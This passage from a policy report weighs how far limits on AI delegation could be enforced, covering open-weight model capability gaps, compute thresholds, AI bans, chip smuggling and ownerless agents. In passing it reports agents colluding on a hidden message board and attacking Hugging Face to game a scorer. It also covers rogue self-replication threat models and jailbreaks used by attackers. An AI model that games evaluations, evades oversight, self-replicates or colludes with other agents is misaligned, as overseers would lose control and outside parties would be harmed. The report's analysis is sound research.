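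The lag looks longer on some other tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a published set of science questions, GLM-5.2 answered 91% correctly and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93%. On an unpublished test of rewriting whole programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Scores on the science test are near the maximum, and developers can train for a published test, so it probably misses much of the difference. Rewriting a program is also closer to what a delegator needs, because the model has to finish a long job without correction. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for a Chinese model that was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks.

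Kimi K3, released in July, brought open models closer to the best American models in cyberattacks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had given it a way into a network with no defenders, so a well-guarded company would be much harder to break into. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

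Estimates from the autumn differ on how far open-weight models lag. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers had lost access to rented American chips and American companies were making it harder to train rival models on their models' answers. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

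Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Raschka measures how many days an open model takes to match a score a closed model has already reached. Tom's Hardware also compares current scores, 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If the leader jumps ahead, the difference in points grows at once while the lag in days hardly changes. Results can also differ by task, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

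If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example of a head start, a four-month lag leaves open models half as capable as the best closed ones, and a nine-month lag leaves them about a fifth as capable. A holdout that relied on open models would have to make up the difference by working without human checks. This is a serious handicap in a race for a decisive lead, but it matters much less for ordering groceries or sorting benefit claims, which may need only a certain level of ability. For such work, the lag is the time a holdout has to wait for a free model that is good enough.

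### Who makes them and who runs them

Chinese companies led in open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6 is about 11 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. American competition grew in the autumn, when Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models that companies can run on their own servers. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in November.

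A few developers in a few countries supply open-weight models to a very large number of possible users. An agreement that stopped only American and French companies from publishing weights would leave users everywhere free to download Chinese ones. Even one developer outside the agreement can supply all the scattered users that the agreement cannot reach.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of agents running on private hardware. Downloads are a poor substitute, since a company may download the same file again for each new server, while a single copy can serve thousands of people. Better records exist for use through hosting companies, which run open models for paying customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day by August. AISI allowed 100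 million tokens for each attack on its simulated network, so Fireworks' daily volume was enough for 400,000 such attacks. The paper says this volume was twice what OpenAI's service for programmers had handled at the end of March, though the dates differ and some models may do more work per token than others.

Low prices help to explain the demand. AISI estimates that a full run on its network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A delegator could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. As with research agents, it would still need a way to recognise which attempts succeeded.

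### A trillion parameters on sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows how a limit on training would affect someone who runs an open model. It would require states to put under monitoring any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

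To run at a useful speed, a model's weights should fit into that memory. The space they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fits within 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 | 2,000 GB | No |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | Yes |
| 2.8 trillion | 1 | 2,800 GB | No |
| 2.8 trillion | ½ | 1,400 GB | No |

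Storing a model at one byte per parameter is realistic. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in that format because Z.ai seems to use it for its own customers, and found no significant loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore run on 16 H100s, a number the draft leaves unmonitored, with 280 GB left for the data it holds while running.

The largest open models no longer fit within the memory limit. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would exceed the limit by about 9%. Its owner could compress it further, with some loss of quality, or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory, which the draft does not count, but the model would then run much more slowly. Smaller models also tend to catch up with larger ones, so a memory limit that excludes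 the best open model today may admit an equally good one a year or two later.

The threshold is meant to prevent secret training, and it makes sense for that purpose. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so they would need two years to reach that limit, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026 with about a trillion parameters. The same 16 chips would need more than 11 years at full speed to train that model, but they could run the finished version immediately. This would also be legal under the draft, because Scher and colleagues deliberately allow people to keep using existing models.

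### Why running a model is harder to police than training one

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why he and his co-authors chose to control training in the draft. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Very few places can house a large training run, so inspectors know where to look. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch every group of chips big enough to run it, and either detect forbidden work on those chips or confirm that they run only approved models.

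Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove to a rival state that no copy survives. The weights of the best open models take up about 1,000 GB, which fits on an ordinary storage drive. Developers also save many versions during training and spread copies across many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for models that a company has never released. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards may be too difficult.

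This advice cannot apply to a limit on delegation, because the models that could replace the supermarket's buyers already exist, and many are public. The agreement would have to govern what people do with them, which is the task Barnett hopes to avoid. It would also lose a political advantage of his approach, which is that voters and companies give up less under a limit on training because they can keep using existing AI.

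Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show whether people were approving an AI's decisions. If a cluster was running an approved model and writing purchase orders, its chips would do the same calculations whether or not a buyer studied each order. Inspectors would need other evidence of approval, such as staff records, interviews with employees and logs that a firm could falsify. Relying on such evidence may make enforcement against large organisations easier than Barnett's argument suggests. A supermarket chain has accounts, suppliers and dismissed buyers who can talk, so labour inspectors might catch it without finding its chips. They would be much less likely to catch a four-person company or a criminal group.

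Barnett's argument also assumes that a single breach is enough to cause the harm. If the harm from delegation is cumulative, small clusters matter much less than he says, as long as large organisations comply.

### What stays within a government's reach

Most computing power is still in places that inspectors could find. Barnett acknowledges that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, and that some dangerous uses might need so much inference that only large, monitored clusters could run them. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, smuggling adds unregistered ones, and even a small share of a growing total can be a large number of chips.

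Small users also cannot run as many agents as large companies do. If each agent needs 7 GB of memory for its work in progress, the 280 GB left over on 16 H100s would support 40 agents at a time. Anthropic's busiest internal platform runs about 30,000, which would take 750 such clusters and cost about $375 million. Forty agents might be plenty for a purchasing department, though, and 10,000 firms with 40 agents each would together have 400,000. Small users therefore pose little danger of gaining a decisive lead over a leading laboratory, but they could add a great deal to cumulative harm.

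The volume at Fireworks suggests that many users prefer to use someone else's hardware. Governments could license hosting companies and require them, like banks, to identify customers or keep records. A host can see that a program is sending requests around the clock, but not whether a person reads the results.

This preference may not survive a limit on delegation, because hosting is now cheap and unrestricted. If hosts had to enforce human approval, customers who wanted to avoid it would have a reason to buy chips or use a host abroad. Some companies already have other reasons to run models themselves. PYMNTS reports that banks can use one of Nvidia's open models to transcribe customers' calls on a single chip, without sending the recordings to anyone else.

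The last reply is that open models spread power by letting people use AI without depending on a few companies that could raise prices, read their data or cut them off. AISI adds that open models support safety research that needs access to the weights. Barnett would rather have governments limit chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards cloud services. This would keep chips easy to track but make users more dependent on data centre owners. Someone worried about concentrated power may therefore prefer an agreement with gaps to one that works. But open weights do little to reduce the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a worker replaced by AI loses the same wage whether the model is rented or free.

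### Removable safeguards and public policy

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI finds that people with access to the weights can often undo this training easily. CAISI warns that users who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if it resists manipulative requests well. CAISI tested models only with their built-in safeguards in place, so its results may overstate the protection that remains after users modify them. AISI says no current method guarantees safety, but combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk.

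A safeguard against full delegation would be weaker still. Even if a developer trained its model to ask for permission before every purchase, and that training survived all attempts to remove it, the user could connect a second program that always answers yes.

In 2026, British and American agencies tested open models quickly but had little power over their release. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, but could not have stopped the Beijing company from going ahead. AISI treats the four to seven months by which open models lag behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, though that is not long for a hospital or a power company to replace old systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security.

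American policy has encouraged open models but made them harder for Chinese companies to produce. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported American open-weight models, while the restrictions on rented chips in Asia were aimed at Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the restrictions led Z.ai to delay releases, and adds that DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei chips. Such controls can slow the arrival of new open models, but their only effect on models people have already downloaded is that outsiders may have fewer good chips to run them on.

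The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is below the EU threshold but well above the level at which the draft treaty would prohibit training.

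## What users and smugglers did when AI access was barred

Since 2023, governments and employers have tried to withhold AI services and chips, which are easier to withhold than models people have already downloaded. A ban is a natural experiment if it affects some people and spares similar ones for reasons unrelated to their choices, because the spared group shows roughly what would have happened without the ban. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 and the American order that removed Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 come close to being natural experiments. For workplace rules and smuggled chips, there are only survey answers and estimates.

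The two bans and the workplace rules restricted the use of particular tools, while chip controls restrict both training and use. None of these measures required anyone to keep a person in charge of an AI's decisions.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

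Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation in their profile, the chance of publishing a release fell by about half on the first Monday and Tuesday of the ban. Over the next three working days, it did not differ measurably from that in the other two countries.

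The estimated drop of a half is very imprecise. On a normal day only about 2.4% of these developers published a release. About 960 of the developers were in Italy, so the drop amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing each day. The margin of error runs from a 9% to a 91% fall. Total activity did not fall measurably, and neither did releases by developers without a listed organisation.

A year later the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered over 36,000 developers during the first four working days of the ban and added Spain to the comparison group. They found no significant change in how often Italian developers produced something, though their estimates are consistent with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. Developers closed about a third fewer issues (reported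 bugs and requests), but that result weakens once the economists correct for the number of outcomes they tested. People with newer accounts had more of their proposed changes accepted during the ban, and may also have produced more. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners were slow to notice.

Both papers found that Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches for tools that can bypass such blocks were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than searches in other EU countries would predict. The difference averaged 21 points over the week, and the number of people using one such tool rose by about 9%. The first paper attributes the brief drop in releases to the time developers spent getting around the ban. Search interest faded within days, which the economists interpret as a sign that people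 had found a way back to ChatGPT, though some may have given up. Neither the search data nor the user count shows how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT.

Italian developers could also use other AI, since the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, or the chatbots Claude and Bard. The ban's mild effect on output is only partly reassuring for members of an agreement, because developers in 2023 asked chatbots for help but did most of the work themselves. By 2026, agents were writing much of the code at some companies, and losing them would probably reduce output far more.

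### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company was ordered to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular leading AI model.

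The order left Americans free to use Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off the model for everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Willison (2026), a programmer running a script to see when the model would stop answering, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

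The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so users could not simply switch to the newest rival.

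The Next Web reported that developers were going back to GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and called this a significant downgrade for coding. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured how the change affected 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

| Period | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests per developer per day |
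|---|---|---|
| Before release | – | 4.8 |
| First three days | 82.3% | – |
| Suspension | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| Two weeks after restoration | 26.9% | 5.2 |

The percentages cover pull requests that name a Claude model. During the suspension, 74.6% of these named Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Hua also studied five model upgrades, in which developers chose to switch, and found no increase in merging.

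The better model may still have been useful despite these results. Developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developers who opened them carried out 95% of the merges, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but little about the quality of the code. Three days was also too short for anyone to have reorganised their work around Fable 5. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the tasks developers give to AI. That might also explain why so few returned to Fable 5 in July, although the stricter filter and new limits on its use could have put people off too.

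The suspension led developers to switch models, but there is no sign that they delegated less. An agreement that barred only the most capable models could have the same result.

Almost nobody seems to have got around the suspension of Fable 5, unlike Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off everywhere, whereas OpenAI kept ChatGPT running outside Italy, so Italians could still reach it through other countries. An agreement could make a closed model unavailable everywhere if every country that hosts it took part, but a single haven with its own copy would give users in member states a way around the ban. National Law Review points out that such controls can apply to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model automatically, so a company could also breach them without any employee deciding to.

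### Breaking the rules at work

Employers restrict AI far more often than governments do, and their staff often ignore the restrictions. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In their report, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

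The wording covers breaches of company policy as different as pasting a customer list into an approved chatbot and using a forbidden one. Only 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so some of those who admitted a breach were probably thinking of general confidentiality rules. People may also under-report breaches that could get them dismissed, even in an anonymous survey.

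In October 2025 Microsoft reported a British survey in which 71% of about 2,000 employees said they had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved, and 51% said they did so every week. Unapproved does not mean forbidden, since many employers have never decided either way. Microsoft also has a reason to draw attention to the problem, because it sells AI tools to companies that want to replace the unapproved ones.

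The Melbourne survey's most important result for a limit on delegation is that 66% of respondents said they had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Their employers may well have believed that a person was in charge of that work. If the supermarket chain's buyers behaved the same way, the chain could sign an agreement in good faith and keep all its buyers, and the AI could still be doing the purchasing.

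### Smuggled chips

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records, so the estimate relies on scattered reports about individual deals.

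Prosecutions give a minimum estimate of chip smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That is roughly 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme that allegedly involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers. That sum would buy about 80,000 chips at the same price, but the true number must be lower because the servers' price also covers other parts. The second case may be larger because smuggling grew or because policing improved, so the increase is a poor guide to whether the controls are failing.

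Even if the median estimate is right, the controls could be working fairly well. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a million restricted chips in a year without the controls. If they smuggled in 140,000, the controls kept out 86%. The companies' computing power would fall by less than 86%, because they could also buy weaker chips legally, use Chinese ones or rent restricted chips abroad. The delays at Z.ai after Washington tightened the rules on rented chips suggest that these substitutes did not fully make up for the loss.

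### How evasion affects total use

A ban can reduce AI use even when many people evade it. In a hypothetical office, 100 people each hand ten hours of work a week to AI. The employer forbids it, and 45 of them carry on, but only for eight hours each because they have to be careful. Total use falls from 1,000 hours a week to 360, even though a survey would show that almost half the staff break the rule. If those 45 broke it only once a year, use would fall to almost nothing. If the employer banned just one tool and everyone switched to another, total use would not fall, even though nobody was evading the ban.

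The evidence rarely distinguishes between these cases. The Melbourne survey did not include similar workplaces without rules for comparison, and the Italian studies measured interest in circumvention but not how much people used ChatGPT. Only the Fable 5 study comes close to measuring total use, and it tracks public code from a small group of developers. No study appears to have measured how much a broad ban on AI reduces delegation when people have nothing similar to switch to. Both government bans ended within a month, before users had time to form lasting habits of evasion or restraint.

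Cumulative harm, such as the gradual loss of human influence, depends on total AI use, so a rule that some people evade may still be worth having. By the earlier estimate that 16 chips can run about 40 agents, 140,000 smuggled chips could run 350,000 agents at once. That is a dozen times as many as on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, but few compared with what large companies could run openly without restrictions.

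When a single breach is enough to cause harm, the most determined evader matters much more than average behavior. Barnett's lower figure for training a leading model was 10,000 chips, which is also the low end of the smuggling estimate. The smuggled chips probably went to many separate buyers, but a state that gathered 10,000 of them in one place could attempt a large training run, even if the controls had stopped nearly all other shipments.

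## Case reports of criminal groups and agents with no accountable owner

The American government could get Claude Fable 5 switched off within hours because Anthropic held the model and had a business to lose. If an agent had no owner, the government would have nobody to send the order to. To last, such an agent needs money, computing power and copies of itself in more than one place, and there must be no person who can stop it.

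In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR describes an agent that gets loose through theft, release or escape, earns money, rents chips and spreads over so many hidden sites that the authorities cannot close them all. METR found no decisive barrier to this, but it was reasoning about future systems. Qu, Zhao and colleagues define a similar agent in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), but theirs must also change its methods when platforms block it. They expect these agents soon but acknowledge that none fully meets the definition yet. A cap on training would not prevent such agents, since they could run on existing models.

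### Earning more than it costs to run

An agent can support itself financially if its expected income covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model from the developer MiniMax that reportedly costs about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, to run continuously. That would leave $32, but the two figures come from different systems, and the source for the $200 is a LinkedIn post by the man who built the agent.

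Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can sustain themselves for long. Agents did poorly in both the freelance test and the office shop, which supports their caution, though both used models from 2025.

The best-known agent with money of its own is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey put on Twitter in June 2024. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that it asked for and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Fans then launched a digital token in its honour that reached a speculative value of $1 billion. Later agents can't count on similar gifts or speculation. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind still depend on one source of income, usually issuing such tokens.

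An agent with no owner might earn more from crime than from honest work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise income could drift into spam or phishing without anyone intending it. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI policy, argues that competition among agents would push the price of honest online work down to the cost of running the agents, making crime more attractive. Neither work documents an ownerless agent that has supported itself through crime.

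### Renting chips and making copies

The best tests of the other needs come from RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by UK AISI. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company, installing them on new machines and staying there. In the first round of spring 2025, models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with the identity checks that many providers require. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding on a single attempt could have been as low as 7%.

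UK AISI reports that leading models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% two years later, though only in controlled, simplified environments. The testers simulated payment services and cloud providers where they could, and tested each step separately. A model that fails a necessary step probably can't replicate, and even one that passes every step may fail to combine them. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four consecutive stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. It might be able to try again, unless a failed attempt exposed it.

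Independence also costs money. An agent that buys answers from a hosting company pays only for what it uses, but the host can cut it off. An agent that runs its own copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 leading chips, which would cost about $5,400 a week at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. Forty agents sharing the chips would each have to earn $134 a week, which is about what MiniMax's figure implies, but a lone agent would have to cover the full rent itself.

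Qu and colleagues expect a group of copies to persist if it makes new copies faster than hosts shut old ones down. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every ten days and hosts remove a copy after twelve. The group then doubles about every six weeks. If hosts need only eight days, the group halves every four weeks, even though hosts miss many copies at any given time.

Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that a small group survives. If hosts remove copies after twelve days, a group that starts with one copy has an 83% chance of dying out by chance, compared with 16% for a group that starts with ten. These figures assume that hosts find copies one at a time. A provider that recognised the pattern and removed all the copies it hosted at once would do far more damage.

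### Who can still switch it off

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked on agents that hold their own crypto wallets, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it. Some developers store the key and the agent's program in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. One developer said he had no access to his agent's email or Twitter account.

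Other interviewees doubted this made the agents independent. A manager at a crypto finance company pointed out that the AI models and the platforms where the agents act are still centralised. The developer without access to his agent's email said his company lets customers choose who controls updates: one person, several people jointly, or a vote under rules stored on a blockchain, so somebody can still intervene. When Truth Terminal became rich, Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, which suggests he had some control over them.

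*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval, but whoever runs the servers can still shut the agent down. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of such designs, places agents that fund their own operations in one of the categories with the fewest entries.

Agents without an owner may become more common, because some customers prefer them. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said investors trust these agents because no human holds the keys, so nobody can suddenly sell everything and leave investors with worthless tokens. Most of the interviewees build or promote the technology, so they may overstate this demand. But developers have a commercial reason to give up control, and Hyperdimensional gives a first-hand account of well-funded people who intend to release self-supporting agents for art or out of conviction. Barnett rates the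 release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse.

### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most serious documented case of agents acting outside human control involved agents with an owner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in its training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal system in May, although the company had meant to keep them apart. In July, OpenAI ran a test in which agents had to break into pieces of software. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Without any person telling them to, agents stuck on these tasks set up a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

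METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The attacking agents wanted a passing score. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the correct answer but assumed the scorer would reject how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

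These agents fell well short of meeting the four needs of an ownerless agent. OpenAI paid for the computing, and Hyperdimensional notes that the agents neither copied their weights nor looked for other chips to run on. OpenAI could stop them and later locked away the main model's weights. But its staff did not connect the agents to the break-in until 20 July, more than a week after it began. One team had seen the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in July did not know what these signs meant.

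OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and that the safeguards in its public products cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold in a later test. METR did not investigate those claims. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR says the report notes any important redaction.

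The case exposes a weakness in a delegation agreement that requires people to approve only goals and results. OpenAI's staff had set the goal in this test, and the agents did the damage while pursuing it. Such an agreement would have allowed the test as OpenAI ran it.

### Spies and extortionists

Criminals and spies are more familiar outsiders, since people still run their operations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got Claude to take part by telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

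The spies had signed no agreement to limit delegation, but they still didn't delegate everything to Claude. One reason may be that Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though models have improved since. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained too little technical detail for others to verify it.

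Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Such a campaign would once have needed far more people. Larger operations also have a reason to automate. Many scam centres in Southeast Asia rely on trafficked workers, who can escape and talk to the police. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in April 2025 that the region's scam centres make just under $40 billion in profit a year. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime warned that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI, though Europol did not claim to have found one.

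Such reports can't show how common these actors are. Anthropic could describe its two cases because the attackers used its servers, but nobody has similar access to an open-weight model running on a criminal's own machines. Two reported campaigns would imply four in total if companies catch half of them, and two hundred if they catch one in a hundred. As with the smuggling prosecutions, a rise in reports could simply reflect better detection. The lack of reports about ownerless agents is also weak evidence that there are none, because people have little reason to look for an agent that pays its bills and bothers no one.

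### Deterring an actor that signs nothing

A penalty deters if the chance of suffering it, multiplied by its severity, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. An agreement on delegation could add a penalty for criminals, but delegating work to AI lowers their chance of getting caught. Suppose each member of a fraud ring has a 2% chance per year of talking to the police. In a ring of 50 people, the chance that at least one talks in a given year is 64%. If AI does most of the work and only three people remain, that chance falls to 6%.

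State-backed spies are easier to deter in one respect, because other governments can retaliate against the state behind them. But those governments must first prove who was responsible, and a state could sign the agreement while groups it sponsors ignore it.

Qu and colleagues doubt that legal liability would achieve much against an ownerless agent, because courts need an owner they can find. They consider giving agents a limited legal status so that people could sue them and courts could fine them, similar to some lawyers' proposals for companies without human members. They worry that people would use this status to avoid responsibility, and prefer to let courts freeze an agent's funds and hold liable those who release it or profit from it.

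Hyperdimensional is more hopeful that agents can be given a reason to obey the law. It argues that losing money would set back any agent with a long-term goal, whatever the goal is. If every agent had a permanent identifier, authorities could freeze the assets of those that commit crimes and let the others trade. A complete ban would remove the incentive to obey the law and drive all agents into crime. The argument assumes that agents understand the rules they face. OpenAI's agents kept attacking for days because they had misjudged how the scorer worked, and agents that misjudge rewards could also misjudge penalties.

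### Pressure on hosts and payment services

Authorities can instead hinder such actors through the businesses they depend on. Spam offers a precedent. In November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host that spammers used to control their networks of infected computers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two thirds almost at once, but recovered within months as spammers moved elsewhere. Payment processing was more concentrated. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues found that three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied.

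Agents that use crypto could avoid the banks. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the network level, and that some sellers of AI services already accept crypto. But a government could require these companies to check their customers' identity, a step that was hard for models in RepliBench. The companies that issue the largest dollar-linked tokens can also freeze them, so an agent would have to keep its money in something like bitcoin to avoid freezing.

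Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from, shows how hard it can be to apply the law to software that nobody owns. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Its use dropped sharply but continued, because its core programs ran on a blockchain and nobody could change them. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that these programs were not property that the Treasury could block, since nobody could own them. Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands still won convictions against developers of the service.

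The owner of a machine with a sealed processor can unplug it but cannot see what a customer's program is doing, so the owner may not know which customer to cut off. Hu and colleagues also describe networks that pay private individuals to contribute chips, so authorities would have to persuade many small hosts instead of a few large ones. An agreement that relied on hosts would need to cover these networks as well as the big cloud companies.

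Even a good test for ownerless agents would mostly flag innocent customers if such agents are rare. Suppose 100 of them are hidden among a host's million customers, and the test catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,100 customers, of whom 95 are ownerless agents. The host would have to cut off everyone flagged or investigate more than a hundred customers for each agent it found. If 10,000 of the million were ownerless agents, about half of the flagged customers would be agents. Governments would need an estimate of how common these agents are before imposing such checks, let alone mass monitoring, and case reports cannot provide one.

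## Legal texts that exempt the military and national security

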